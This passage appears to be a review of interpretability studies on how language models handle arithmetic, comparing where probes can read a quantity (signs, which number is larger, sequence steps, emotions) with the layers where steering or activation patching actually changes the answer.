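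Steering failed on Phi-4 at the strength that worked in the other models, for two reasons. Its wrong signs had a median lead of 17.8 on determinants, several times that of the other models, and steering cut the lead roughly in half, so the wrong sign stayed well ahead. Writing the sign was also spread over about 15 late MLPs, and the two that the team steered accounted for only 19% of the total contribution. Much stronger steering, with α = 12 at a single layer, flipped 12 of 57 determinant errors, so Phi-4 does respond to the direction. The team had predicted the failure at the original strength in writing before running the test. In total, 23 of their 29 scored predictions were correct.

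The same study shows that a negative result can depend on the test. In Llama, steering flipped the sign in 71 of 189 held-out determinant errors. Replacing a single late MLP's output in these solutions with its average from correct solutions in which the model had written the same sign repaired 8 errors at one layer and none at the other. These MLPs behave much the same way in correct and incorrect solutions, so the replacement adds little that could fix an error.

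### The flag for "largest so far"

In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the directions for the two numbers' sizes come together at the second number, and MLPs turn the pair into a yes-or-no flag. Hindupur and colleagues patched these directions one or two at a time to test whether the model uses them.

Suppose the clean prompt asks for the maximum of 60 and 10, and the corrupted prompt asks for the maximum of 3 and 10. Patching the first number's size from the clean run into the corrupted run makes the model answer 3 rather than 60, so the patch changes which position the model treats as holding the maximum, but not the number it copies from there. The table shows how often patches produced this predicted wrong answer in 400 test pairs, judged by the first digit.

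| What the patch replaces | First number differs | Second number differs |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state at the first number, layer 13 | 7% | not tested |
| Size direction at the first number, layer 13 | 94% | not tested |
| Both size directions at the second number, layer 14 | 81% | 95% |
| Flag direction at the second number, layer 15 | 100% | 66% |

Replacing one direction worked much better than replacing the whole state, probably because the whole state brings other details of the old number with it. In one example, replacing the state for 20 with the state for 96 made the model answer 26, which combines the first digit of 20 with the last digit of 96.

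They also found 12 MLP neurons, six each in layers 14 and 15, that carry out much of the comparison. Holding these neurons at their original values while patching the two size directions greatly reduced the effect of the patch. This makes it less likely that the patches work through an unrelated shortcut.

Such shortcuts are a risk here because the team found several of the directions with distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching it changes the answer. Like a probe, this method can overfit. With 16 training examples, one direction worked every time on those examples but only 69% of the time on new ones, so the team trained on 128 instead.

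With three numbers, the model sets such a flag at each number after the first to mark whether that number is the largest so far. For 40, 75 and 12, the flag is "yes" at 75 and "no" at 12. An attention head in layer 20 then attends from the last token to the position of the maximum.

The evidence for three numbers is weaker. Patches in this task often left the model's answer unchanged, so the team measured the shift in its scores instead. Patching the flags moved those scores towards the predicted answer.

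They also leave the last step unexplained. For 12, 40 and 75, the flag is "yes" at both 40 and 75, and the model has to choose the later one. The team suggests that the model may check the flags from the last number backwards, but did not test this. They don't claim that the model needs these directions, since their patches only show that the directions are enough to change the answer.

### Number sequences in Llama 3.1 8B

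*Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B* (Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares where a probe can read a quantity with where a patch can change the answer. Each prompt lists 16 numbers that go up or down in irregular steps of at most 9, then repeats them with a constant added. In one example, the first part includes 411, 417 and 409. The second part adds 33 to each number and stops at 444, 450. The next number should be 442, because the step after 417 was −8.

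Llama missed the next number by 4.3 on average, which the paper presents as strong performance, but repeating the last number would miss by 5 on average if all the steps are equally likely. The patching experiments used 100 sequences that the model continued correctly, so their results describe the cases where it found the pattern.

The team fitted linear regressions for two quantities at every layer. At 409, the step of −8 became readable after layer 7, with an R² above 0.8, and stayed fairly stable through the first 16 layers. At 450, the last number became gradually harder to read after layer 8, which the team takes as a sign that other information in the hidden state increasingly obscures the number.

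The fitting method may exaggerate this decline. The regressions had no penalty on large weights and used only 4,500 examples to fit 4,096 weights. Under textbook assumptions, this makes the held-out squared error about eleven times as large as it would be with unlimited data, so a small loss of clarity could look like a large one. Also, the fact that a probe can read a step does not show that the model computed it, because the probe may be doing the subtraction.

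To test whether the model uses the step, the team ran a corrupted prompt in which every number was 100. They copied in one token's hidden states from the clean run, from a chosen layer through the last. They also copied the final token's queries, which determine where it attends. If the model adds a stored step of −8 to the last number, it should now answer 92.

The probability of 92 rose sharply only when the team copied the token 409 starting at layer 14 or later, so a probe could read the step about seven layers before the patches worked. The model may still use the step before layer 14. A patch that starts at layer 7 also covers layers 14 and above, so it should have worked too if the model simply ignored the step until then, but it had little effect. The team thinks that starting earlier mixes the two runs in a way that disrupts the calculation.

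By contrast, the model still uses the last number around layer 15, several layers after probes began to read it less well. This follows because the model answers 92 by combining the copied step with the 100 in the corrupted prompt.

The team also tested how the final token finds the right step. Attention matches the final token's query to a key at each earlier token, then reads out that token's value. The team swapped the keys of 417 and 409 but not their values. This should send the model to the step before 417, which is +6, and make it answer 456. The probability of 456 rose and that of 442 fell, but 442 stayed ahead, so the keys only partly determine which step the model uses.

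### Do the best layers for reading and for intervening coincide?

In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use what a probe reads, for emotions instead of arithmetic, in three models that process text, audio and images. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, probes worked best at layer 27, the last of its 28 layers, and steering worked best at layer 20. Adding a direction for joy at layer 27 had no more effect than adding a random one. Across the three models, the best layer for probing ranged from 29% to 100% of the depth, and the best layer for steering ranged from 48% to 74%.

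Wang and colleagues report a 26-fold gap, but that figure compares steering four layers at once with steering layer 27 alone. Steering layer 18 alone was about 7 times as effective as steering layer 27, and its 95% interval just included zero. Layer 27 is also the last layer, so no later layers can act on a change made there.

| Study | Property | Where it is readable | Where intervening works |
|---|---|---|---|
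| Agarwal and colleagues | Sign about to be written | Lens lead peaks in the last quarter | Last quarter in four models, hardly at all in Phi-4 |
| Hindupur and colleagues | Which number is larger | Layer 14, at the second number | Layers 13 to 15 |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | Step in a sequence | From layer 7 | From layer 14 or 15 |
| Wang and colleagues | Emotion | 29% to 100% of the depth | 48% to 74% of the depth |

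In the three arithmetic studies, the two locations match closely for number comparison, match roughly in four of the five models for signs, and are about seven layers apart for sequences. The match for signs is partly a result of the method, because the researchers chose the layers to steer from the last quarter and used a direction taken from the output layer. The same edit had almost no effect at two layers nearer the middle, but the sign may lie along a different direction there.

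None of the three arithmetic studies steered along the weights of a fitted probe. The most direct test would be to fit a sign or order probe at every layer, push the hidden state along each probe's direction by a comparable amount, and plot the share of answers that change next to the probe's accuracy.
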